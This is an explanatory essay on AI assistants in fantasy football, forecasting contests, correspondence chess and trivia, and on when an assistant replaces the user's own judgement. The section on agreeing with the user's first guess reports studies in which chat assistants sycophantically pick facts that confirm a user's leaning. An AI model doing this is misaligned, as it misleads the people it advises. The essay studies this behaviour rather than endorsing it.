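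Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Combining it with the what-if exercise was no better and may have been worse. Participants still thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective one. Picking a captain differs from drafting a document, but nearly every captain recommendation assumes that the player will start, and a manager can look for that assumption in seconds.

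Explanations and confidence figures have a more mixed record. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask a question before answering, summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations. People also rely less on a chatbot that expresses uncertainty in the first person. This helps only if the chatbot expresses uncertainty about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it adds "I'm not sure" to everything, users will trust its good advice less too. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence did no better than showing its reasons alone.

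According to the same summary, questions that make people reason about an AI's answer did help them spot flawed claims. The questions have to come at the right time, though. *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026), a position paper without data, argues that an AI tends to turn half-formed thoughts into clear conclusions too early, which may crowd out the person's own view. If this is right, even a research aid can shape a manager's decision when the manager asks it for "the main points this week" before looking at anything else.

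### An assistant that refuses to answer

In the most extreme design, Ming re-tuned the lowest-tier open model to withhold answers and prompt people to reason instead. She then had ten teams of three forecast with this "Socratic" model. This was in addition to her main study, in which she sorted people by how they worked with an AI.

Nine of these 30 people (30%) reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study. If one team of three hadn't done so, the share would have been 20%, so the experiment can't show that the refusal changed how people worked. The nine in this experiment scored 4.2 on Ming's scale, where lower is better, close to the 3.8 of the nine in the main study.

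The would-be copiers scored 14.9, while people who could copy had scored 10.4 and people without any AI 14.7. Someone who planned to copy an answer and couldn't would plausibly do about as well as someone with no AI, but Ming doesn't explain how she recognised would-be copiers when there was nothing to copy. Average satisfaction was between about 1 and 2 out of 10. Some of the frustration may have been with a weak model rather than the refusals. For comparison, Ming gives no satisfaction scores from the main study, where people could get direct answers.

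Withholding answers makes forecasts less accurate now if the AI is the better forecaster, and users have to put in more effort. But they might learn more, and some might enjoy forecasting more. In the chess training experiment, players whose app pointed out opportunities without naming the move learned more than those who could also ask for the move.

The chess app explained afterwards what the players had missed, whereas Ming's model never gave an answer. People may mind a withheld answer less if they get an explanation later, although no experiment has compared the two designs. People's purpose also matters, since club players train to get better at chess, while Ming's participants came to make forecasts and may not have wanted to be taught.

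### Agreeing with the user's first guess

An assistant can also make a user's decision worse by supporting whatever they already planned to do. Chat assistants tend to agree with what users seem to think, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that a striker is back in form and asks an assistant. The assistant lists three encouraging facts, and the manager reckons that each is twice as likely to turn up if the striker is in form. The odds of 1.5 to 1 double three times, to 12 to 1, so the manager is now 92% sure. But if the assistant was picking facts to suit the manager's hunch, it would have found three encouraging ones whether or not the striker was in form. In that case they are not evidence of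 the striker's form, and the manager should still be at 60%. The manager's arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the assistant searched neutrally is wrong.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, the chatbot gave another example that fitted the rule. Somebody who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which also fits their guess and so doesn't help them see that it is wrong.

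Of the people who used the chatbot with its ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random sequences of even numbers. Few in the ordinary-chatbot group were right, but the group became more confident. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, but too few to explain a fivefold difference. The puzzle exaggerates the danger, because it was designed so that agreeable examples were almost useless, whereas a real assistant usually supplies some facts that count against the user's view.

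A larger experiment suggests that those facts matter. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes, usually after telling it their leaning.

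The assistants offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet after the conversation, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations more similar than those of people who had no AI. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average person above 55% of unaided people. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

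When the researchers told the assistants to be more supportive, participants' choices converged less, but they didn't diverge more than without AI. Sycophancy did some harm, but the useful information in the replies usually outweighed it. The tasks were new to the participants, so they had no reason to be attached to their first leaning. A supporter who has picked the same striker as fantasy captain for three seasons may be harder to persuade.

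It is unclear whether people want this much agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them, but not that its advice was more useful. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like agreement up to about the level today's assistants provide.

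The advice to write down an answer before asking works best when the assistant can't read that answer, because its reply is then a separate second opinion. In the trivia tournament, an AI's agreement was usually a good sign because it had not seen the team's answer. If the player types "I'm thinking of Saka" into the chat, the assistant's agreement is weaker evidence that the choice is right.

### What developers ask of their models

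OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version dated 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

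That is more demanding than leaving people the final decision. A manager who copies a captain pick every week still makes the final decision, but doesn't get better at choosing captains.

OpenAI also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model may point out overlooked consequences, such as that the user may regret an angry email, but "its role is to support that process" of reflection, and the user decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that the company values human autonomy and does not want its models pursuing their own idea of what benefits humanity.

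Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a firm default for direct opinions. Users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to want to hear it. When comparing job offers, for example, the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states them openly and lets the person correct them. The same principle would let an assistant remember that a manager prefers cautious picks, as long as it mentioned this when recommending a cautious captain.

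Anthropic publishes a document with a similar purpose, a constitution for its model Claude. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. An outsider can check a single reply against a rule fairly easily, whereas guidance about character leaves more to the model's judgement in each conversation. When Anthropic's researchers looked for users handing over their judgement to Claude, they took the stakes into account and classed asking for direction on a minor decision as only a mild case.

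These documents describe intentions, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A manager asking whom to captain is a mildly difficult case, because a quick answer gives the manager what they want at that moment, while a few facts and a question might do more to improve their own ability to choose.

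### The Companion and the betting tip

The Fantasy Premier League Companion is an assistant built for fantasy football. According to AI Central's *Draft Intelligence* (2026), it came out of a five-year partnership that the Premier League signed with Microsoft in July 2025, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It draws on more than 30 seasons of match data and on records from the fantasy game, such as which players managers are buying and captaining. Managers can ask questions in ordinary language, compare players and get suggestions.

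The Companion makes suggestions as well as supplying facts, so it does not always leave the last step of the analysis to the manager. Its data on other managers' captains could also work as a recommendation, since a manager in a hurry can pick the most popular name. That isn't necessarily bad, as the top 1,000 managers also owned more popular players than average. AI Central cites no test of whether managers using the Companion score more or think harder.

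Rival products go further. ChatFPL recommends captains, and some fantasy platforms for Italy's Serie A let managers delegate the choice of line-up by automatically picking the highest-scoring valid one from their squad. AI Central argues that when everyone uses the same tools, the advantage passes to human judgement. The advantage could also disappear, leaving more of the league to luck.

Unlike a captain choice, a bet can be likely to win and still be a bad one. The earlier £5 bet, which returns £12.50, breaks even at a 40% chance. The bettor gains 37.5p on average if the true chance is 43% and loses 25p if it is 38%. The reply "back the home side" leaves out that probability. A more useful reply would estimate it, compare it with the 40% and point out that the bookmaker's odds already reflect a lot of information. Most AI systems on ForecastBench did worse than the market price, so a small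 gap between an assistant's probability and the odds is more likely to be the assistant's error than a sign of a good bet.

The interests behind the assistant also matter. Cheng and Houben worry that an AI company's sponsors could appear more often in its travel recommendations. A bookmaker's own assistant would have a clearer conflict of interest, because the bookmaker profits when customers lose.

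Some bettors want help to stop. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar case from OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to prevent impulse orders of sweets and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. That respects the user's choice and does little harm if the user regrets the cake. One question would be weak protection for a gambler chasing losses, who would also confirm. OpenAI's separate aim of minimising harm gives its models grounds to do more for the gambler.

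### Three replies to "Whom should I captain?"

Suppose a manager who owns Fernandes, Haaland and Saka asks an assistant whom to captain in the opening round described earlier. No experiment has tested this exact question, but the evidence suggests what effect different replies would have.

An evidence-only reply might read: "Projected points are 7.45 for Fernandes, 7.35 for Haaland and 7.03 for Saka. Saka came back late from the World Cup and may not start." The manager has to make the choice, and the assistant remains a research aid. Baseball fans given facts this way picked more winners, although that result is still uncertain. Managers who wanted to copy an answer would have to use their own judgement, as in Ming's experiment, but they would lose very little here because the projections are so close. The main drawback is annoyance, since the reply does not answer the question.

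A recommendation with reasons and confidence might read: "Fernandes, but it's close to a coin toss. He has about a 51% chance of outscoring Haaland. This assumes that both start, so check the team news before the deadline." The 51% follows from the 0.1-point gap if the difference between the two players' scores has a standard deviation of six points. Most managers would probably follow this advice. Reasons alone don't stop people from accepting bad recommendations, but this reply includes an assumption that the manager can check. That makes it similar to the exercise that worked best in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

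That check can be worth more points than the pick. Captaining the player with the higher projection every week, when the difference is 0.1 points, gains about four points over 38 rounds. If Fernandes has a minor injury, plays only the last ten minutes and scores one point, a manager who captained him instead of Haaland loses about six points in one round.

The bare pick is "Captain Fernandes." In an ordinary week it scores as many points as the longer recommendation and takes a second to read. But the manager can't tell from it that the choice was nearly a toss-up, or that it depended on Fernandes starting. A manager who enjoys choosing captains would not find out that there was a real choice to make. If the manager asks for a bare pick every week and copies it, the assistant becomes a decision substitute.

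There is still a good case for answering directly. The manager asked a direct question, and many players use AI to save time. In the meal experiment, copying the AI would have produced better results than any design that made people think, and in the 2024 meta-analysis people made results worse on average when the AI was better than they were. A manager may also enjoy planning transfers but find choosing a captain a chore. An assistant that gives such a person a list of facts overrides a sensible choice about where to spend effort, which is the paternalism OpenAI warns against.

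The argument is weaker for strong managers, because it depends on the AI being the better judge. The seven chatbots that Reuters followed chose worse captains than the top 1,000 managers but scored about the same as the average manager, who would therefore lose little by copying them. Even for that manager, it would be worth adding "if he's fit" to the pick.

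## When a research aid becomes a substitute for the decision

The designer of an assistant can let each user decide whether to treat a recommendation as the final decision, but contest organisers have to set a rule, because entrants want to know in advance how much help they may take. These rules differ widely, partly because organisers want to protect different things and partly because some rules are easier to enforce than others.

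### Contests for people and contests for bots

Metaculus's general contest rules (2025) allow people to use AI as long as their final submissions "reflect their own decisions and understanding". The site describes its contests as tests of forecasting and reasoning skill, so this condition is presumably meant to reserve the prizes for people with that skill.

In one early 2026 contest, the condition mattered for jobs as well as prizes. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) use the same wording on AI and allowed Bridgewater, an investment firm, to approach successful entrants about jobs. A recruiter gains little from finding someone whose forecasts came straight from a chatbot, because the firm could ask the chatbot itself.

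Metaculus can disqualify anyone it judges to have broken the rules, but it is hard to see how it would know. Before paying winners, it may ask for proof of identity, tax forms and payment details, none of which shows how they arrived at their forecasts. It is also hard to tell from the forecasts themselves, since a good forecaster and a good chatbot will often give similar ones.

Metaculus checks bots more thoroughly. Its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) requires bots to post their reasoning with each forecast, and their makers must share the code or a description of how it works and let staff inspect it. These contests measure how well AI forecasts by itself, so their basic rule, "No human in the loop", is the reverse of the one for people.

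Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark*, the 2024 announcement of the first contest in the series, prohibits bot owners from letting their own forecast on a question influence the bot's. Owners may start the program by hand each day, but they may not copy its forecasts onto the site themselves. They may improve the bot during the contest and test it on closed questions, but they may not change it in response to its forecasts on open questions. Suppose an owner sees the bot give a ceasefire a 90% chance, thinks this too high and adds a general instruction to be more cautious. The owner's opinion about the ceasefire has then changed the forecast, even though the instruction doesn't mention the ceasefire.

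Bots may use other people's public forecasts, including those on Metaculus, so the contest still allows some human judgement. Owners may use their own judgement to decide how their bots work in general, but not to influence forecasts on particular questions. Nobody can see whether an owner previews forecasts at home, so this part of the rule depends on honesty. In 2024 each question was open for only 24 hours, which left little time for tampering.

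Metaculus also separates people from bots by account. Bots may enter the Metaculus Cup but can't win its prizes (Metaculus, 2026), so the bot that won the summer Cup wasn't eligible for one. They can win money in the site's Market Pulse contests. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) passes on an invitation to create a bot account, and a reply on Astral Codex Ten quoted it to a doctoral student who had asked whether they could submit forecasts from their lab's prototype. Separate accounts only work when people are willing to admit that a program did the forecasting, so they don't prevent someone from quietly copying a chatbot's numbers into an ordinary account.

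In autumn 2025, Metaculus (2025) ran a student contest with the research organisation RAND under a blunter rule: "Bots/automation: Not permitted." A student who asks a chatbot for a probability every evening and types it in has not automated anything in the usual sense. But the general rules apply to anything the contest's own rules don't cover, so this student would probably break the condition about their own decisions, while one who used a chatbot only for background would not. Of the $10,000 in prizes, $3,000 was for comments that judges found clear, substantial and useful to decision-makers. Such prizes used to be a fair way to reward understanding, but chatbots can now write good comments too.

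### Engines allowed, friends banned

Under the current rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026), players "must decide their own moves". Before deciding, they may consult any publicly available source, including chess engines, books, game databases and endgame tables. The 2026 edition adds that every rated event must allow computers.

Players may follow an engine that is far stronger than any human, but they may not ask another person for advice, even a friend who plays worse than they do. The federation treats it as misconduct to let somebody else choose the moves or act as a consultant, except among teammates in a team event. It also forbids copying one opponent's moves in a game against another.

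The federation doesn't give its reasons, but plausible ones are that most players can get a strong engine and organisers could hardly detect its use, whereas only some players have a grandmaster for a friend. The rule therefore mainly protects equal access to help. Players are required to decide their own moves, but nobody can enforce this when a player always chooses the engine's first move, because someone who studied the position for days and agreed with the engine could play the same moves.

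The federation does ask for an explanation in one situation. If a game is unfinished when play closes, an adjudicator decides the result, and a player who claims a win has 14 days to send supporting analysis. Without that analysis, the claim counts only as a claim to a draw. Writing "the chess engine says I am winning" is not enough, and quoting the engine's moves and evaluation may not be either. Players typically have to describe in words how they would win. But the adjudicator only needs to know whether the position is won, so players don't have to show that they worked out the explanation alone.

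The parents in one children's fantasy league chose almost the opposite rule. In The Irish Times' *In the sad world of AI parenting, ignoring your children* (2026), a father quotes a message from their WhatsApp group saying that "the boys are the managers and they make the decisions". Parents could offer guidance, but "only human brains" were allowed, which ruled out ChatGPT. The parents seem to want the boys to choose, and any help to come from a conversation with an adult. Equal access can't be their main concern, because some parents know far more about football than others.

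The father's case shows that a family could follow the ban on AI and still defeat its purpose. He started his son's team by randomising a squad. The boy spent ten minutes moving players around and then lost interest, and the father is now tempted to pick the team himself. He would be doing so without AI, but the boy would no longer be making the decisions.

### Putting a price on help

The organisers of the 2026 QANTA trivia tournament let teams consult AIs but award fewer points for a correct answer if they do. On each part of a bonus question, the moderator asks the team for its agreed answer and whether it wants to see the AIs' answers. A correct answer earns 10 points if the team commits without looking and 5 if it looks. A team that looks can also earn 1 point by declining to answer when neither the people nor the AIs had it right.

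Under the new rules, a correct answer earns 10 points if the team commits without looking at the AIs and 5 if it looks first. Ignoring the single point for declining, looking raises a team's expected score only if its chance of being right without looking is less than half its chance after looking. At the 2025 tournament, 81.7% of final answers were right, which would put that threshold at about 41%. Confident teams that year were right 78% of the time before seeing the AIs, so they would average 7.8 points by committing and at most 5 by looking. Unsure teams were right only 4% of the time before looking, and looking would raise their average from 0.4 points to roughly 3.5.

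Even if the AIs were never wrong, a team that is more than 50% sure of its answer would do better to commit. So players' own knowledge keeps some value in this contest however good the AIs become, unlike in the other contests that allow AI. The rule is also easy to enforce, because the moderator controls what the players can see.

The game does less to make teams think once they have paid for the AIs' answers. The captain has only five seconds to discuss them with the team, hardly enough to read two explanations. The point for declining rewards doubt only slightly. If the people and the AIs have just one answer between them, and it has a chance *c* of being right, giving it is worth 5*c* points on average and declining is worth 1 − *c*. Declining is therefore the better choice only when *c* is below one in six.

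### Four tests

Most organisers don't have a moderator in the room, so they need a way to tell whether a player's own judgement shaped the final decision or the AI substituted for it. Players who want to be honest with themselves need one too. The four obvious tests can each give the wrong answer.

The choosing test depends on who performs the choosing stage. It works fairly well for picking a fantasy captain, where the assistant can compare three players and leave the choice to the manager. It fails for probabilities, because a forecaster who wants a good Brier score should submit their honest estimate. Once the analysis has put the chance at 65%, there is nothing left to choose, so an AI that does only the analysis has in effect made the decision too.

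Under the 2026 trivia rules, a team may take over an AI's buzzer in the races, so that people decide when to answer and the AI decides what the answer is. The timing and the answer both affect the score, so the choosing test can't determine whose decision it was.

A person passes the simple form of the evidence test if they would have chosen differently given different evidence. Someone who copies the AI also passes, because different evidence would have changed the AI's answer and therefore theirs. Copiers can be identified by keeping the AI's answer the same and changing what the person could have found out. For instance, a manager who uses the assistant as a research aid will drop the captain it recommends on learning that he is injured.

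A friend could test whether a fantasy sports manager still checks the AI's captain picks by passing them on each week for a season. In five of the weeks, the friend secretly swaps in a player with a known injury doubt, then tells the manager just before the deadline. A manager who would notice half of such swaps has only a 3% chance of missing all five. Shaw and Nave did something similar in the laboratory, secretly having an assistant give wrong answers to some puzzles.

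People who clearly decide for themselves can also fail the evidence test. A supporter who captains their own club's striker every week, whatever the news, ignores the evidence, but no AI is making that decision. The test shows whether people respond to reasons, and they can make their own decisions without doing so.

The explanation test is whether the person can explain the choice. Metaculus's condition about "understanding" suggests this test, and chess adjudicators apply a version of it. But bots in the Metaculus contests explain every forecast, even though no person decides the individual questions. Anyone who has read a chatbot's reasons can repeat them, while a trivia player who recognises the right name on sight may have no explanation.

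It is harder to pass the explanation test by repeating the AI's answer if the questioner asks about something the answer did not cover and the forecaster cannot consult the AI. For example, someone who has thought about a 65% forecast should be able to say what news would lower it to 50%, while someone who has only memorised the reasons for 65% will probably have to guess.

The overruling test is whether the person could overrule the AI and sometimes does. The first condition excludes people who lack the time, permission or knowledge to disagree. The second can only be judged from a long record, because a manager who would overrule the AI's captain pick 5% of the time still has a 14% chance of never doing so in a 38-week season. If the AI is good, someone who checks every pick carefully may also have had no reason to disagree.

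People can fake disagreement with an AI, even to themselves. A forecaster who adds one percentage point to every AI forecast differs from the AI on every question, but worsens their Brier score by an average of only 0.0001 if the AI's forecasts are well calibrated. It is more informative to look only at questions where the person wrote down a clearly different answer before seeing the AI's. If they sometimes kept their own answer and sometimes gave it up, and can explain what made the difference, their judgement was probably involved.

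### Four hard cases

The table applies each test to a case where people might reasonably disagree about who decided.

| Case | Who chooses? | Would different evidence change it? | Can they explain it? | Do they overrule the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who enters a chatbot's picks | The chatbot | No | Only by repeating the chatbot's reasons | Could type something else, but has no permission to |
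| Forecaster who writes 40%, then adopts the AI's 65% | Unclear | Only if they weighed the AI's reasons | Perhaps | One question can't show it |
| Manager who always takes the first of three suggestions | The manager, but only formally | No | Only by quoting the assistant | Could, but never does |
| Forecaster who defers because the AI has the better record | The AI | Only evidence about the AI's record | Can explain trusting the AI, but not the forecast | Could, but has decided not to |

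The easiest case is an employee who enters an AI's picks without choosing them, as Scout Digital's staff do for its chatbot teams. Metaculus would not allow people to enter a bot's forecasts by hand in its bot contests, although it lets owners start their programs manually. Copying a number takes no more judgement than starting a program, but organisers can't tell whether the person copying a forecast has changed it while entering it. An employee who checks the picks every week and may correct obvious mistakes, such as choosing a captain who broke his leg that morning, has some influence on the team even in weeks when there are no mistakes.

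A submitted forecast doesn't reveal whether the forecaster used an assistant as a research aid or as a substitute for their own decision. Suppose two people each give a bill a 40% chance of passing, ask an assistant, see 65% and submit 65%. The first learns from the reply that the bill has already cleared its committee and thinks this news justifies the higher figure. The second reads only the number. Both move the whole way to the AI's figure, so their weight of advice is the same. But if the committee news had been about another bill, the first forecaster, who used the assistant as a research aid, would have noticed and stayed near 40%, while the second would still have submitted 65%.

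A forecaster who writes down 40% before seeing the AI's estimate may still let the AI decide. If they always submit the AI's number, their first estimate has no effect on the submission. Over many questions, though, the first estimates become useful evidence. People who weigh new facts for themselves will seldom arrive at exactly the AI's figure, so a long run of submissions that match it suggests copying.

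The simplest check for the manager with three suggestions is to shuffle the list. If the manager would still take the top name, the order of the list determines the captain, and shuffling it makes the choice random. If the manager would instead look for the name with the highest projection, they are following the AI's ranking, and the other two suggestions don't affect the choice.

A manager may notice that the assistant's top three captains are usually within half a point of each other and reasonably decide that choosing between them isn't worth their time. If they then always take the first name, they have made a judgement about captaincy in general, but the assistant still chooses the captain each week.

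Copying an AI's forecasts is easiest to defend when the AI has a better record than the forecaster. The best bots nearly matched the professionals in the spring results from Metaculus (2026), so copying a good one will usually improve a hobbyist's score. But a forecaster who copies every answer and checks the AI's record once a season, ready to switch if it slips, decides only which AI to use. In a contest the size of Metaculus's bot tournaments, which have 300 to 500 questions a season, the AI would decide every forecast.

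### The argument from the last word

Players who copy an AI often defend themselves by pointing out that they pressed the button. The argument behind this defence runs as follows:

1. A decision belongs to whoever could still have changed it at the last moment.
2. A player who sees the AI's answer can change it or reject it until the deadline.
3. The AI can't submit anything unless the player does so.
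4. Therefore the final decision belongs to the player, however much the AI contributed.

The second and third premises are true of anyone who adopts an AI's answers instead of delegating to it, so the argument depends on the first. The usual objection is that people can have the last word without using it, like a manager who signs a pile of letters without reading them. The premise also implies too much. It would make Scout Digital's employee the real manager of the chatbot's team, because the employee could type in a different captain. It would also make every bot's forecast its owner's decision, because the owner could switch the bot off before a question closes.

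A player who has the last word is responsible for the result. A fantasy football manager who could have read the team news can't blame the assistant when the captain turns out to be injured. But people can be responsible for things they did not work out themselves, as an office manager is for letters that someone else drafted. Having the last word therefore doesn't show that the player's own judgement produced the decision.

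The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A woman could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to partners such as banks, which made the actual decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The European judges held that when a bank relies so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under that law, because companies could otherwise get round the rules by treating it as mere preparation. A forecaster who nearly always submits the AI's probability closely resembles such a bank, which favours looking at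 the pattern across many cases. But the law protects people from decisions that others make about them, and a choice of fantasy captain has no such effects.

Defenders of the last-word argument can reply that choosing a good adviser is itself a judgement, and often a difficult one. This is a better reply than pointing out that the human presses the button. Patients aren't expected to diagnose themselves, but one who picks a good surgeon has decided well. Likewise, a hobbyist who compares several chatbots, notices which is best on elections and follows it has done something a careless player would not.

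Choosing which AI to copy takes judgement, but it is judgement about a source rather than about the question. In Metaculus's bot contests, an owner may choose the model and write its instructions, and the forecasts still don't count as human. It would be inconsistent to count forecasts copied from an AI as human because the person who chose the model submitted them from an ordinary account. People who are good at choosing and instructing an AI can compete in the bot contests, which reward that skill.

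The reply gets stronger as the choice of adviser becomes more specific. A forecaster who copies one chatbot for a whole season has made a single choice, and will submit much the same numbers as everyone else who copies that chatbot. A forecaster who uses one model for elections and another for interest rates exercises somewhat more judgement. The trivia players in 2025 chose between two AIs on each question, using what they knew of the subject and how well each explanation fitted the clues. Choosing an adviser in this way is almost the same as judging the question.

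The first premise would therefore be more plausible if it said that a decision belongs to a person who had the last word and whose judgement of that particular question could have changed the answer. This excludes the employee, the copier and the manager who always takes the first name, but includes the forecaster who read about the committee vote, even though they submitted the AI's number.

### Matching the test to the purpose

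A player who cares only about accuracy doesn't need the four tests, because the most accurate entry may come from someone who fails them all. Such a player should instead record each time they overrule the AI and check whether doing so gains or loses points on average. If it clearly loses points, it makes sense to stop overruling the AI, although this would make it a decision substitute.

The explanation test is the most useful for learning, provided the player answers follow-up questions without the AI. The evidence test also helps, because it gives the player practice at noticing when a recommendation no longer fits the facts, a skill they will need without the AI. The choosing test is too weak for this purpose, because a chess player who picks from three good moves an engine has suggested gets no practice at finding the moves. The chess club members who could call up the best move at any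 time also improved less than those who could not.

Fairness is harder, because an organiser has to apply the test to other people, and all four depend on what somebody thought or did at home. It is more practical to control access, as QANTA's moderators do, or to let everyone use the same tools, as the chess federation does. Where neither is possible, organisers could ask the leading entrants to explain a few of their forecasts in a live conversation. This would be imperfect, since an honest forecaster may not remember why they said 65% three months earlier, and a copier could study the questions beforehand. But the copier would at least have to learn something about the questions, which Metaculus's present rules for people do not ensure.

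For players who enjoy making the picks, the choosing test is the right one, and they can apply it themselves. But someone who mainly enjoys the research could pass all four tests and still lose most of the fun.

The choosing test is strict enough for the parents in the WhatsApp group. In his ten minutes with the team, the columnist's son wanted a goalkeeper he had heard of, more Liverpool players and Haaland. A forecaster would think his reasons were weak, but he made the choices himself, which is what the league's rule was meant to allow.
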